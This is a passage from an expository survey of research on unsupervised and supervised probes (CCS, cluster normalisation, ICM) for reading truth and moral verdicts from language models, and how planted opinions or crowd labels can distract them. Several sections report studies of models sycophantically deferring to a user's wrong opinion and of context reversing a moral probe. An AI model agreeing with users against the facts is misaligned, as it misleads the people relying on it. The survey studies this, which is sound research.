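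Alice's opinion is random, so it matches the review about half the time, and a probe that tracks one should score about 50 per cent against the other. In Chinchilla, all the unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion and failed on the review. This time the CCS probes didn't split by seed. A plot of the three directions in which the activations varied most showed two large groups, one for each of Alice's opinions, each divided further by the reviews' sentiment. The researchers saw the same failure at the other layers they tried.

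The supervised probe recovered the sentiment, so the activations still encoded it despite Alice's opinion. But the opinion was more prominent, and the unsupervised methods could only use prominence to tell the two apart.

A single mention of Alice's view was enough to produce the effect in Chinchilla and T5-11B, but T5-FLAN-XXL needed more. The researchers tried zero to seven mentions and settled on five for this model, with lines such as "She says it's clearly positive." Even then, some of its CCS probes tracked Alice's view and others tracked the review's sentiment. The researchers suspect that instruction tuning made the model more robust. If so, the effect should be weaker in present chat models, which have had far more instruction tuning and are the models whose moral verdicts people want to read.

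Farquhar and colleagues concede that the feature the probes found might have nothing to do with Alice's beliefs. Her opinion contains the word "positive" or "negative", and so does the end of each text. A probe that detected only whether the two words were the same would produce exactly the same results, so their data can't separate the two explanations. In the toy example, the third entry would then be "the last word repeats an earlier one", which doesn't involve anyone's opinion.

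The prompt states that people always copy Alice, so a model that predicts text should expect the speaker to copy her too. The probe might then track which ending is likely, or what the imagined speaker will say. This seems at least as plausible as the probe tracking an opinion the model ascribes to Alice.

### Alice and the companies

A prompt that doesn't state an opinion on each item would rule out simple word-matching. Farquhar and colleagues built such prompts from DBpedia. Each prompt shows three worked examples in which Alice picks the topic of a text from two choices. She is always right in the plain version, but in the altered version she picks the wrong topic whenever the right one is "company" because, according to the prompt, she is an anti-capitalist who avoids the word. A fourth text follows, which she has not yet classified.

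Half of the test texts were about companies, and the other half came from the remaining thirteen topics. The researchers set each probe's sign using only those thirteen topics, because a probe that was wrong about every company might otherwise have had its sign reversed and passed as accurate.

In Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's answer on company texts, while the rest gave the correct topic. Nearly all the probes did well on the other topics, so those that gave Alice's answer had not simply failed. Two researchers with the same model, data and method could therefore get opposite readings on half the items because their probes started from different weights.

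PCA and k-means still gave mostly correct answers on company texts, although a plot of the activations showed four groups, divided by both the choice and whether the text was about a company. Farquhar and colleagues take this as a sign that these methods remain sensitive to the altered prompt. They may be right, but the methods' accuracy didn't drop, so the experiment is better evidence against CCS than against unsupervised probes in general.

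The other two models didn't show the effect. Probes on T5-FLAN-XXL were accurate throughout. Probes on T5-11B mostly learned to distinguish companies from everything else, with or without Alice's politics in the prompt, and scored only about 60 per cent on the other topics.

Calling this opinion "implicit" is a slight stretch, because the altered prompt states outright that Alice always gives the wrong answer on companies and that she will avoid the word in the next example. The endings of the contrast pairs matter more, though they are less noticed. In each pair, Alice says "Choice 1" or "Choice 2", and on a company text, the ending where she gives the wrong topic accurately reports what she would say. A probe that tracked whether the whole text was accurate would also follow Alice. So it's hard to call the probes that follow her mistaken without first deciding whether the question was about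 the text's topic or about Alice's answer.

### The professor prompt, and agreement with PCA

In the fourth experiment, the researchers compared three prompts that a careful person might write, without planting anything in them. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions on which models tend to repeat common misconceptions. The default prompt asked whether an answer was true or false. The "literal" prompt began with advice to interpret each question literally and to avoid common myths. The "professor" prompt presented the same advice as instructions given to a Professor Smith.

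Chinchilla's unsupervised probes did poorly with the default prompt and better with either of the other two, especially under PCA and k-means. The choice of prompt therefore affects what the probes find. The improvement doesn't show that they had begun to read the professor's beliefs, because the literal prompt also helped and it mentions no character. Farquhar and colleagues see no principled way to pick the right prompt for reading what a model knows. Results on the two T5 models were less systematic, and most on T5-11B were near chance.

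Laurito and colleagues later repeated the comparison on Mistral-7B, using true and false statements from CommonClaim because they found too many ambiguous questions in TruthfulQA. CCS averaged 66 per cent with the default prompt, 73 with the literal prompt and 76 with the professor prompt. A supervised probe reached 81 per cent with all three. The information a linear probe needs was apparently equally available each time, and the longer prompts only made it easier to find without labels.

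The fifth experiment compared CCS with PCA item by item. If two methods with accuracies $a$ and $b$ made their mistakes independently, they would agree on a fraction

$$ab + (1-a)(1-b)$$

of the questions. For two methods that are each 80 per cent accurate, that is 68 per cent. Using an average over ten CCS seeds, Farquhar and colleagues found more agreement than this formula predicts in every combination of model and data set. They take this as a further sign that the consistency condition contributes little.

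The conclusion is probably right, but agreement between the two methods is weak evidence for it. Suppose half the questions are easy, so both methods always get them right, and half are hard, so each method is right 60 per cent of the time. Both methods are then 80 per cent accurate overall, and they agree on 76 per cent of the questions even if their mistakes on the hard half are independent. Almost any two methods would agree more often if some questions were harder than others. PCA's failures on the "Banana" and Alice prompts are stronger evidence, because there it made the same unusual mistake as CCS.

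### Cluster normalisation

Laurito and colleagues proposed a repair. Their method, cluster normalisation, tries to make the normalisation step remove the distraction as well:

1. Record the activations for both texts of every contrast pair, as for CCS.
2. Average the two activations of each pair, which gives one point per question.
3. Group these points with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense clusters and decides for itself how many there are.
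4. Within each cluster, subtract the average of the "positive" texts from each of them and divide by their standard deviation. Do the same for the "negative" texts.
5. Train a CCS or PCA probe on the results.

The toy example shows why this can work. Averaging the two texts of a "Banana" pair gives (0, 1, 0), and averaging those of a "Shed" pair gives (0, −1, 0), so the points fall into two clusters. All the "positive" texts in the "Banana" cluster are (1, 1, 1), so subtracting their average turns every entry to zero, including the troublesome third one. We can add a fourth entry that is +1 if the ending fits the review and −1 if it doesn't. Averaging the two texts of a pair cancels this entry out, so it can't affect the clusters. Each cluster has about as many positive reviews as negative ones, so the entry's average within the cluster is about zero and the subtraction leaves it in place.

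Laurito and colleagues trained 50 probes per setting on 70 per cent of the data and tested them on the rest. They applied only the ordinary normalisation to the test items, so the gains don't depend on sorting new items into clusters. The results for Mistral-7B, in per cent, were as follows.

| Prompt | CCS | CCS with clusters | PCA | PCA with clusters | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 53 | 77 | 51 | 81 | 94 |
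| Alice's stated opinion | 56 | 77 | 68 | 69 | 85 |
| CommonClaim, default | 66 | 65 | 66 | 66 | 81 |
| CommonClaim, professor | 76 | 76 | 79 | 79 | 81 |

When the prompt included Alice's opinion, clustering raised CCS's accuracy from 56 to 77 per cent, against a ceiling of 85. PCA gained almost nothing, but Alice's opinion had affected it less to begin with. Clustering made no difference on CommonClaim, which had no planted feature to remove.

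Alice's opinion distracted the probes less than in 2023. Only a few CCS probes on Mistral-7B tracked it, although most scored near chance on the reviews. Near-chance accuracy therefore doesn't show that a probe tracks someone's opinion, because a probe that tracks nothing scores the same. Laurito and colleagues also tried five other models of modest size, including Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B. Alice's opinion often distracted their probes, though less than it had distracted Chinchilla's. Clustering made the probes worse on one of the five, Phi-2.

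Alice's dislike of companies had no such effect on Mistral-7B. Most CCS probes gave the correct topic on company texts, and none came close to giving Alice's answer every time. The model's own answers did shift to match Alice's opinion, and their accuracy on company texts fell from 96 to 39 per cent. In Llama-3-8B, it fell from 97 to 17 per cent. Laurito and colleagues suspect that smaller models represent Alice's implied opinion less clearly than Chinchilla did. People hope that an unsupervised probe will still identify the correct topic when the model's answers follow a character's opinion, and most of the probes on Mistral-7B did.

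### When the opinion is not a separate cluster

Cluster normalisation works only if the distraction divides the questions into groups that a clustering algorithm can detect. Alice's stated opinion does this because it is always one of two words, but her attitude to companies would not. Even if the clustering separated company texts from the others, "Choice 1" would still be the right answer about half the time in each cluster, and Alice's answer about half the time. Neither feature would have a large average to subtract, so both would remain and the probe could still learn either one. Laurito and colleagues couldn't check this because they had no distraction to remove.

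Canavan and colleagues may have found a case of this kind. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, a model from 2024, a mathematics problem with one correct and one incorrect solution, and trained probes to identify the better one. The altered prompt added, "I'm not sure, but a professor said the answer is", followed by the number from one of the two solutions, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one of the solutions usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. Cluster normalisation did not appreciably improve either CCS or PCA.

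They don't say why, but one possibility is that the professor gives a different number each time. To tell which solution the professor favours, a model has to compare that number with both solutions, and the results may not form two clear clusters. The design also weakens the word-matching explanation, because the contrast pairs end in "True" or "False" and the professor uses neither word. A probe could still depend on a match between two numbers, but only if the model had already connected that match to the claim.

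Cluster normalisation can also remove too much. It assumes that the average of a contrast pair holds no information about the answer, an assumption that Laurito and colleagues acknowledge needs more study. But the average does contain the review, which a model could easily represent as positive or negative. If the clusters separated positive reviews from negative ones, every text ending in "positive" would be right in one cluster and wrong in the other. Subtracting the averages would then erase the feature the probe was meant to find.

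This risk looks greater for moral items. Descriptions of torture and descriptions of helping a neighbour differ in many ways that a clustering algorithm might pick up, and within a cluster of cruel acts the verdict hardly varies. It would vary more among contested acts. Suppose a cluster contains acts that most people approve of, and the default assistant approves of 90 per cent of them. An entry for the assistant's verdict would be +1 for 90 per cent of the "acceptable" texts and −1 for the rest, with an average of 0.8. Subtracting that average would leave 0.2 for the acts the assistant approves of and −1.8 for the others. This would remove popular opinion and leave the verdict mainly where the two disagree. That would be nearly ideal for a moral probe, but the clusters would have to follow popular opinion by chance, because nobody chooses how the texts are grouped.

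### Newer models

Nobody seems to have published an exact rerun of the five experiments on a model released in 2025 or 2026. The professor experiment on Llama 3.1 8B comes closest, but it used a model without instruction tuning, so it can't show whether instruction tuning protects current chat models.

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, ran CCS 100 times on Gemma 3 27B, a chat model from 2025. They kept the 70 probes that classified at least 90 per cent of basic factual questions correctly in an otherwise empty prompt. After a long conversation about consciousness or chakras, many of these probes did worse than chance even on basic science questions. Nobody in the prompt had offered an opinion about those questions, so the result doesn't test the effect of a stated opinion, but it does show that context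 can still affect a CCS probe on a newer, instruction-tuned model.

The same study is one of the few here to include moral items. Lampinen and colleagues trained a supervised probe on yes-or-no questions about ethics, then told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two factual questions with reversed answers. The probe then scored unethical answers as more ethical than ethical ones. They found a similar reversal in Qwen3 14B. They suggest that the direction may have tracked which answer counts as correct behaviour, and had matched ethics only because the two normally coincide. Although the preamble was an instruction rather than an opinion, and this probe was trained with labels, the result is a reason not to assume that moral probes are unaffected by stated opinions.

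*When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) found that models agreed with a user's wrong opinion on factual questions 63.7 per cent of the time on average. Describing the user as a beginner or an expert made little difference, which suggests that Alice's credentials may have mattered less than the statement of her view. These figures describe the models' answers, not probe results. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested probes on science questions where a 70-billion-parameter Llama model sometimes gave in to a user who had answered first. Probes trained on four other types of truth and falsehood worked on all four, but none of them worked on the cases where the model gave in.

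Some evidence suggests that models represent truth and deference separately. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) compared a direction for factual accuracy in Gemma 3 with one for sticking to an answer when the user objects. Pushing activations along the accuracy direction improved the model's answers but did little to stop it from changing them when the user objected. Pushing along the other direction made it change its answers under objection much less often, with little effect on accuracy. So a newer model may well contain both features, and an unsupervised probe could confuse them. Which feature is more prominent probably varies by prompt.

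### If the prompt reports a moral opinion

None of these experiments trained a CCS probe on moral prompts that included a third party's opinion. Applying their results to moral questions therefore means extrapolating, mostly from tasks about sentiment, topics and arithmetic.

Suppose a researcher collects several hundred descriptions of acts from an online forum. Some include the remark "most people think this is wrong" and others "most people think this is fine". Each contrast pair consists of a question about whether the act was wrong, answered once with "yes" and once with "no". The model may then represent whether each answer agrees with the reported majority, as Chinchilla apparently did with Alice's opinion. This feature satisfies the consistency rule and survives normalisation, so a probe could learn it. The Alice prompt was similar, since it included the statement that everyone agreed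 with her.

A remark that appeared in every prompt would do less harm. If all the descriptions said "most people think this is wrong", the prompts that agreed with the majority would be exactly those ending in "yes", and ordinary normalisation would remove that difference. A general statement could still cause a problem if it had different implications for different acts. For example, "People in this village condemn every lie", placed before each description, would imply something different for lies than for other acts, much like Alice's dislike of companies.

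The mistake would also be harder to notice than in Farquhar and colleagues' experiment. They assigned Alice's opinions at random, so probes that tracked her opinions did no better than chance on the reviews. On a forum, the reported majority usually agrees with the default assistant. If they agreed on 85 of 100 acts, a probe that read only the remark about the majority would match the assistant 85 per cent of the time and seem accurate.

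It's unclear whether moral prompts would distract a probe more or less than film reviews did. A review's sentiment is usually obvious, but a model's verdict on a contested act may be weak and easily outweighed by a clear statement of what people think. On the other hand, it took five mentions of Alice's view to distract the probe on the instruction-tuned T5 model, so a single remark might not be enough with a modern chat model.

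Alice's opinion has no effect on what a reviewer wrote, so a probe that follows it is reading the wrong thing. Moral cases are less clear because other people's opinions can affect whether an act is wrong. For example, keeping one's shoes on in someone's house is ruder where most people mind. If a probe's score for that act rises when the prompt says that most people disapprove, the probe may have switched to tracking popular opinion, or the model may have changed its verdict because of the disapproval.

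## Popular opinion as the source of labels

A supervised moral probe can learn popular opinion even when no prompt mentions it, because it is trained to predict labels that researchers usually get by asking people. In two of the largest collections, ETHICS and the Commonsense Norm Bank, "wrong" means roughly "wrong according to the raters".

### Who decides what counts as wrong

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns et al., 2020) introduced ETHICS, a set of more than 130,000 English examples about justice, duties, virtues, well-being and everyday morality. Most of the scenarios come from English speakers in the United States, Canada and Great Britain working on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. For the section on everyday morality, these workers wrote pairs of short scenarios in which the narrator does something clearly wrong in only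 one of the two. The researchers avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment.

Other workers then relabelled the scenarios, and the researchers discarded those with too much disagreement. For justice, duties and the short everyday scenarios, at least four of five raters had to agree, and for virtues, all three did. For well-being, where the task is to say which of two situations is more pleasant, a majority of seven was enough. The longer everyday scenarios come from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and users vote on whether the poster was in the wrong. The researchers kept posts with at least 100 votes and at least 95 per cent agreement, and removed highly political or sexual ones.

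Some of the labels are explicitly based on other people's views. Workers were supposed to set aside any unusual tastes of their own and rank the well-being scenarios as a typical person from the United States would. In the justice section, a claim counts as reasonable if an impartial observer could see why an everyday person would make it. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to test whether models can predict widespread moral judgments. The labels suit that purpose but are less suitable for a moral probe, because a probe that learns to predict them has learned to predict a judgment about what most people think.

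"Most people" also refers to a narrow group here. Nearly all the British and North American raters had agreed on each of the everyday items in the test set, but Indian annotators matched the labels on 93.9 per cent of those items. Carelessness may explain part of the gap.

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues built the Commonsense Norm Bank to train Delphi, a model that judges everyday situations (*Can Machines Learn Morality?*, 2021). The bank combines 1.7 million judgments from five existing data sets, including part of ETHICS. The largest source, Social Chemistry, takes situations from two Reddit forums, an advice column and a collection of short stories. Crowdworkers wrote rules of thumb about them, such as that it's rude to run the blender at 5 am. For another source, Moral Stories, workers received a norm and wrote one action that follows it and one that breaks it, so each action's label was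 fixed before anyone judged it.

The Norm Bank inherits all these judgments unchanged, and Jiang and colleagues don't describe any agreement threshold of their own, so one label may reflect agreement among several raters and another a single worker's rule of thumb. They state in a footnote that the collection "represents the values and moral judgments of the crowdworkers" and that they don't endorse particular judgments. They follow a procedure that the philosopher John Rawls proposed in 1951, which looks for common patterns in many people's moral judgments. They call the result descriptive and say that any conclusion about how people or machines ought to act would need further argument. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a critique of Delphi, adds that all the source data sets draw on Reddit, and that the forum "Am I the Asshole?" provides all or much of the text in three of them.

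Labels based on popular opinion can still be right. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* argues that crowds may judge uncontroversial cases well, and appeals to Condorcet's jury theorem. If each rater is more likely to be right than wrong, and they judge independently, a majority is more reliable than any one of them. Suppose five such raters are each right 80 per cent of the time. At least four will agree on the right answer for 73.7 per cent of items and on the wrong answer for 0.7 per cent, so about 99 per cent of the items that pass the ETHICS threshold would have the right label.

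Raters who share a culture also share its prejudices, as Jiang and colleagues warn, so the independence of their judgments is doubtful. Even if the theorem applied perfectly, it would show only that the labels are morally correct. A model's moral verdict can be mistaken, just as a person's can, and a probe for the model's own verdict should report that verdict even when it is mistaken.

### What majority labels reward

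If 1,000 acts are labelled by popular opinion, and the default assistant's verdict matches the label on 950 of them, a probe that reads popular opinion perfectly scores 100 per cent, while a probe that reads the assistant's verdict perfectly scores 95 per cent. The second probe's other 50 readings count as errors, even though the assistant's verdict is what a moral probe should read.

Training has the same preference. The usual loss for one item is $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the score that the probe gives to the item's label. If both probes give 0.99 to whichever answer they read, their average losses are

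$$L_{\text{popular}} = -\ln 0.99 \approx 0.01, \qquad L_{\text{verdict}} = -0.95\ln 0.99 - 0.05\ln 0.01 \approx 0.24$$

The verdict probe can reduce its loss by making less confident predictions, but only to about 0.20, which it reaches by assigning a probability of 0.95 to every answer it reads. The other probe's loss can get as close to zero as its weights allow.

This assumes that a linear probe can read both features equally well. If it could read popular opinion correctly on only 930 acts, perhaps because the model represents it in a more complicated way, the model's own verdict would predict the labels better and training would favour it. Nobody can tell from the labels alone which is the case.

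Removing disputed items weakens the pull towards popular opinion, but it also makes it harder to detect which source the probe reads. Suppose the raters were split on 100 of the 1,000 acts, and 45 of the 50 disagreements with the assistant fall among them. Discarding those 100 leaves 900 acts with 5 disagreements, so the verdict probe scores 99.4 per cent. A test on 100 randomly chosen acts from this set would contain no disagreements slightly more than half the time. The researcher would then have an excellent score without knowing which source the probe reads, and might use it on the contested questions that the filter removed.

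The probe's confidence may not show that a case is contested either. Hendrycks and colleagues also collected about 1,000 long scenarios on which Reddit users were split, and checked whether three models trained on ETHICS were less certain about these than about clear cases. The AUROC was between 0.56 and 0.69, not far above chance. These were whole models rather than probes, but a probe trained on the same agreed items sees no more examples of disagreement than they did.

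Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad describe a similar problem with factual labels, which they consider poor proxies for what a model knows. For example, if a model never came across Bissau in training, a researcher who labels a statement about that city "true" is expecting the probe to find knowledge the model doesn't have.

There is some evidence that probes can read a model's own beliefs even when their training labels record something else. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) trained probes on ordinary statements labeled as true or false, then applied them to a model's own answers. The readings seemed to follow what the model believed, which was sometimes false, and they helped to predict whether it would retract an answer.

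A moral probe trained on raters' labels can find popular opinion, the actual source of those labels, instead of the model's own verdict, because a model trained on an enormous amount of human writing has every opportunity to learn what people condemn. This is less of a problem for probes trained on factual labels. When a model is wrong about a fact, its activations probably hold no record of the truth, so its belief is the closest thing the probe can find.

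### MoralDirection

An early search for a moral direction used no labels in its calculation, but raters' opinions still decided whether it had worked. Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, studied BERT, a model that learned by filling in missing words. They proceeded as follows:

1. Choose a set of positive, neutral and negative actions, such as helping, stealing and lying, guided by the results of an earlier study.
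2. Put each action into several questions, such as "Should I lie?", and average the lists of numbers that the model produces for those questions.
3. Run PCA on the averages and take the direction of greatest variation, $m$, as the moral direction.
4. Score any new phrase with list $u$ as $u \cdot m$, and divide by the largest absolute score, which belonged to "kill people", so that all scores lie between −1 and 1.

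The direction accounted for 25.64 per cent of the variation among the chosen actions. To find out whether it was moral, the researchers asked 29 students, and then 234 people on Mechanical Turk, to answer such questions with "yes" or "no". The model's scores correlated with the two groups' answers at 0.78 and 0.79. Directions produced from randomly chosen verbs correlated moderately at best, which the researchers took as support for their choice of verbs.

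Agreement with raters was a sensible measure for their purpose, which was to test whether a model learns the norms of the people who wrote its training text. They say that such models offer no view on what is actually right. But the measure counts every disagreement with the raters as an error. The model scored "eating meat" at −0.6, while the students' answers averaged 0.0 and the Mechanical Turk raters' averaged 0.8. If a model had its own objection to eating meat, it would produce a similar score, which would lower the correlation.

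In BERT's case, word association is a more likely explanation, since even "eating" scored only 0.1, while the raters gave it 0.8 and 0.9. BERT also has no default assistant whose verdict could be used for comparison. How closely BERT's scores match human ratings also depends on the raters. "Having a gun to defend myself" scored −0.7, exactly the same as the students' rating, but the Mechanical Turk average was 0.0.

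### Internal Coherence Maximization

More recent work lets the model supply the labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, describes Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which searches for the set of labels that is most coherent according to the model, then fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on them. ICM isn't a probe, because it uses only the probabilities that the model gives to possible labels and doesn't read activations. But it shares a difficulty with CCS, which is that it has to pick out one concept without anyone specifying which.

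The main part of its score is mutual predictability, which measures how likely the model finds each label when its prompt contains all the other items with their labels:

$$\mathcal{P}_\theta(D) = \sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is an item, $y_i$ its current label, $D$ the whole labelled set and $\theta$ the pretrained model. The score also penalises contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same arithmetic problem as correct.

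Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM uses an approximate search, which *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) sets out in full:

1. Give random labels to a few items and resolve any contradictions.
2. Pick another item, choose its label, and resolve any contradictions that this creates.
3. Keep the change if the total score rises. If it falls, keep the change only with some probability, which shrinks as the search goes on.
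4. Repeat until the items have labels, then fine-tune the model on them.

The search starts with only a few labels because it often got stuck on a poor result when it started with a full set of random labels.

ICM can rank labellings that CCS scores equally. Suppose we label 100 acts by popular opinion, and a model gives each label a probability of 0.9 when it sees the other 99. Mutual predictability is then 100 ln 0.9, or −10.5. If we relabel the acts according to Ruth, who condemns every lie, and the model gives each label a probability of only 0.8, the total is −22.3. If the label depends on whether the description contains the letter k, and the model doesn't detect the pattern, each label gets 0.5 and the total is −69.3. ICM therefore ranks popular opinion first, Ruth's view second and the letter rule last, while CCS gives all three labellings the same perfect loss.

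The ranking favors whatever pattern the model can most easily continue. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that ICM can't discover, for example, someone's preference for poems about the sun, because that preference isn't salient to the model. But popular opinion may be one of the most salient patterns that a model of human text has.

### A test on moral items

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, January 2026) applied ICM to moral questions using four base models, which have had no chat training: Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Mistral 7B and OLMo2 13B. The items were 2,024 examples from the Norm Bank and 1,024 from each of four sections of ETHICS, rewritten as claims for the model to label true or false.

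On the Norm Bank, ICM's labels matched the crowd's at least 81 per cent of the time for every model. The chat versions of the same models matched the crowd less often, even with many labelled examples in their prompts. Fine-tuning on ICM's labels worked slightly better than fine-tuning on human labels for three of the four models.

The gains on ETHICS varied by section. On everyday morality, accuracy rose from 65 to 86 per cent for the small Llama model and from 67 to 96 for Mistral. On duties and justice, it rose from about 58 to 80 for the small Llama model and from just under 80 to 94 for the large one. Utilitarian items were the hardest for all four models. Accuracy on them rose from 52 to 60 per cent for the small Llama model, from 49 to 60 for Mistral and from 76 to 82 for the large Llama model.

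Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that pretrained models have latent moral reasoning capacities, which ICM can bring out. Another possible explanation is that the majority's labels are the most coherent ones for these items, and that ICM found them. The accuracy figures can't be used to tell which explanation is right, because the answer key consists of crowd labels. A thoughtful reasoner who departed from popular opinion on one act in twenty would score 95 per cent, lower than the 100 per cent for a labelling that copied it exactly.

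The weak results on utilitarian items don't show whether the model was reasoning or recalling popular opinion, because mutual predictability would be low either way. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the results to the difficulty of weighing consequences for different people, but the items hardly require this. One asks which of two afternoons of hide-and-seek with a younger brother is more pleasant, one where he giggles whenever the narrator catches him or one where he gets tired enough to nap without whining. Reasonable people could choose either, and ETHICS required only a majority of seven raters to agree on these items. Knowing the answer to one comparison also does little to help a model predict the next.

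Alizadeh and colleagues also tested ICM on statements that combine 38 human rights with 213 groups of people, such as women or immigrants. Base models made errors on 12 per cent of the statements, chat models on 10 per cent and ICM on 4 per cent. The correct answers come from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights rather than a poll, which supports the reasoning view. However, the correct answer for a given right is the same for all 213 groups, and uniform labels are easy to predict from one another. Because ICM searches for coherent labels, it would tend to remove exceptions for particular groups whatever the model thought of them. Rewording the statements as ideals reduced errors further, and Alizadeh and colleagues themselves suggested that the models had learned human aspirations.

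### Coherent for whom?

Alizadeh and colleagues present mutual predictability as an answer to the criticism that spurious features can satisfy a consistency rule. It handles arbitrary features such as the letter k, but is much less able to distinguish one person's values from another's.

Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) give the clearest evidence of this in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*. They used ICM to label survey questions for particular groups, such as the people of one country or the supporters of one American party. They then put the labelled questions into a chat model's prompt as examples and asked it to predict the group's most common answers to new questions. The model was right 71.7 per cent of the time for countries and 81.9 per cent for political groups when ICM supplied the labels, compared with 71.2 and 81.0 per cent when the examples used the group's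 real answers.

The coherence of ICM's labels contributed to its performance. When Mahbub and colleagues made the labels less coherent but equally accurate, performance fell by about eight percentage points on both surveys. The method's benefit also varied by group. Compared with a prompt without examples, it significantly improved results for Democrats and Republicans, but not for Independents, who presumably have less of a shared outlook. Results didn't improve significantly for Nigeria or Russia, and they got worse for Brazil.

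The questions covered politics and social issues, not judgments of individual acts, so the result doesn't transfer directly to ETHICS. Still, one pretrained model produced useful coherent labels for groups that disagree with each other. These labellings can't all be the model's own verdict, so coherence alone doesn't show that a labelling is. The experiment also doesn't show whose values ICM finds when the prompt names no group, as in the study by Alizadeh and colleagues. The values of an average English-speaking rater seem a plausible guess for a model trained largely on English text.

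Canavan and colleagues tested a method related to ICM that needs less compute. A model labels items, sees its own labels as examples in the next prompt, and repeats the process. Like most methods in the study, this one followed political leaning more than factual correctness. On online comments, it did better than the other unsupervised methods and was the only one of them that followed sexual explicitness more than toxicity when the prompt asked for sexual explicitness. They did not run ICM's own search or fine-tune any model, so ICM itself might do better or worse.

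The best evidence that coherence doesn't always lead to the popular answer comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. *HalluLens* (2025) notes that the false answers appear often in training data. If ICM simply favored popular answers, it should fail here, but Wen and colleagues found that it matched fine-tuning on the correct labels. Alizadeh and colleagues also report that ICM did much better than human supervision at guessing authors' gender from their writing, so the method isn't limited to repeating human judgments.

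Predicting popular opinion does, in a reasonable sense, require moral reasoning. Delphi accepts killing a bear to save a child but condemns killing one to please a child. A model can't have read a verdict on every such variation, so it has to learn which details people would care about. If "latent moral reasoning" means this skill, the results of Alizadeh and colleagues are decent evidence for it, and the rival reading doesn't contradict them. A model could have this skill without having a verdict of its own, just as a pollster can predict a vote without taking a side. Supporting the stronger claim, that ICM elicits the model's own judgment of what is right, would require items on which that judgment differs from the majority's, and ETHICS was designed to leave out most of those.

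### Truth and accepted belief

Probes for factual truth have the same ambiguity. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) say that such probes probably capture the overlap between facts and widely accepted human beliefs, because models learn mainly by imitating what people write. They mention this as a limitation but didn't test it, and their work covered no moral items. Burns similarly guessed that the models of 2022 represented what a human would say.

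These experiments couldn't have tested whether the probes read truth or accepted belief, because a probe for accepted belief would pass them too. For example, one experiment trained probes on plain statements and tested them on the negated versions. The probes generalised (AUROC above 0.5) on none of the six topics with Llama 2 7B, but on all six with the much stronger Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. This suggests that better models represent truth more consistently, but a probe for accepted belief would generalise in the same way, because anyone who believes a claim also rejects its negation.

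The standard training statements don't separate truth from common belief either. Many come from *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), which uses only simple, uncontroversial claims, such as that eighty-one is larger than fifty-four. The paper doesn't try to distinguish true statements from those that most people, or most educated people, believe. It does distinguish true statements from those likely to appear in training data, which rules out the simpler explanation that a probe just detects likely text.

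TruthfulQA can separate truth from common misconceptions if researchers set the probe's sign on other data. Suppose each of 100 questions has a popular false answer and an unpopular true one. A probe that reads popular belief would choose the false answer every time and score 0 per cent. If researchers chose its sign to fit these same questions, as is usual with CCS, they would reverse it and report 100 per cent. Setting the sign on uncontroversial facts first would keep the score at 0 per cent, showing that the probe reads popular belief.

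Even a perfect score could reflect educated opinion rather than the model's own verdict, because most educated people presumably know the true answers to many of these questions. ICM's success on TruthfulQA is inconclusive for the same reason. It shows that the most coherent labelling did not follow popular misconceptions, but that labelling may still have followed the opinion of well-informed people.

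A moral version of TruthfulQA would need a list of acts that most people misjudge. Researchers can identify common factual errors using reference works and experiments, but somebody would have to decide where the majority is morally mistaken, so the labels would record that person's verdicts instead of the public's. A high score would show that a probe disagrees with popular opinion on these acts, but the probe might only agree with whoever wrote the list.

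## Other people's beliefs and role-played characters

Whether a probe picks up Ruth's or Lucien's view of a lie depends on how separately the model represents other people's opinions from its own, and on what happens to its own judgment while it plays a character. Most experiments on these questions concern facts, but a November 2026 study also read moral activations while models played political characters.

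### What a character believes and what is so

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, gave short stories to Mistral-7B, a small open model. In one, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. Each story came with a statement, such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk", and separate labels for whether Noor would believe it and whether an all-knowing observer would.

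The researchers trained linear probes on the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. Probes on many heads predicted the observer's label accurately. Most probes did no better than chance on Noor's label, but some in the middle layers exceeded 80 per cent accuracy. Probes on a few heads distinguished all four combinations of the two labels.

Zhu and colleagues then edited the activations to see whether these records affected the model's answers. Without editing, Mistral-7B answered 95 per cent of questions correctly when the character's belief was true but only 33 per cent when it was false. Pushing the activations towards "true for the character, false for the observer" raised accuracy on false beliefs to 66 per cent but lowered accuracy on true beliefs to 85 per cent. Pushing them along the direction of a probe for the character's belief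 alone didn't help. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) found a similar separation between a character's view and the observer's in models that process images as well as text.

Zhu and colleagues treat the observer's view as the model's own belief. That is reasonable when the belief is about milk, because the story establishes what is in the pitcher. But a story can't establish in the same way whether a lie was wrong. If the narrator says Ruth was right to condemn the lie, that is one more opinion. A moral version of the experiment would need to replace the observer's label, presumably with the default assistant's verdict.

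### Truth as a type of speaker

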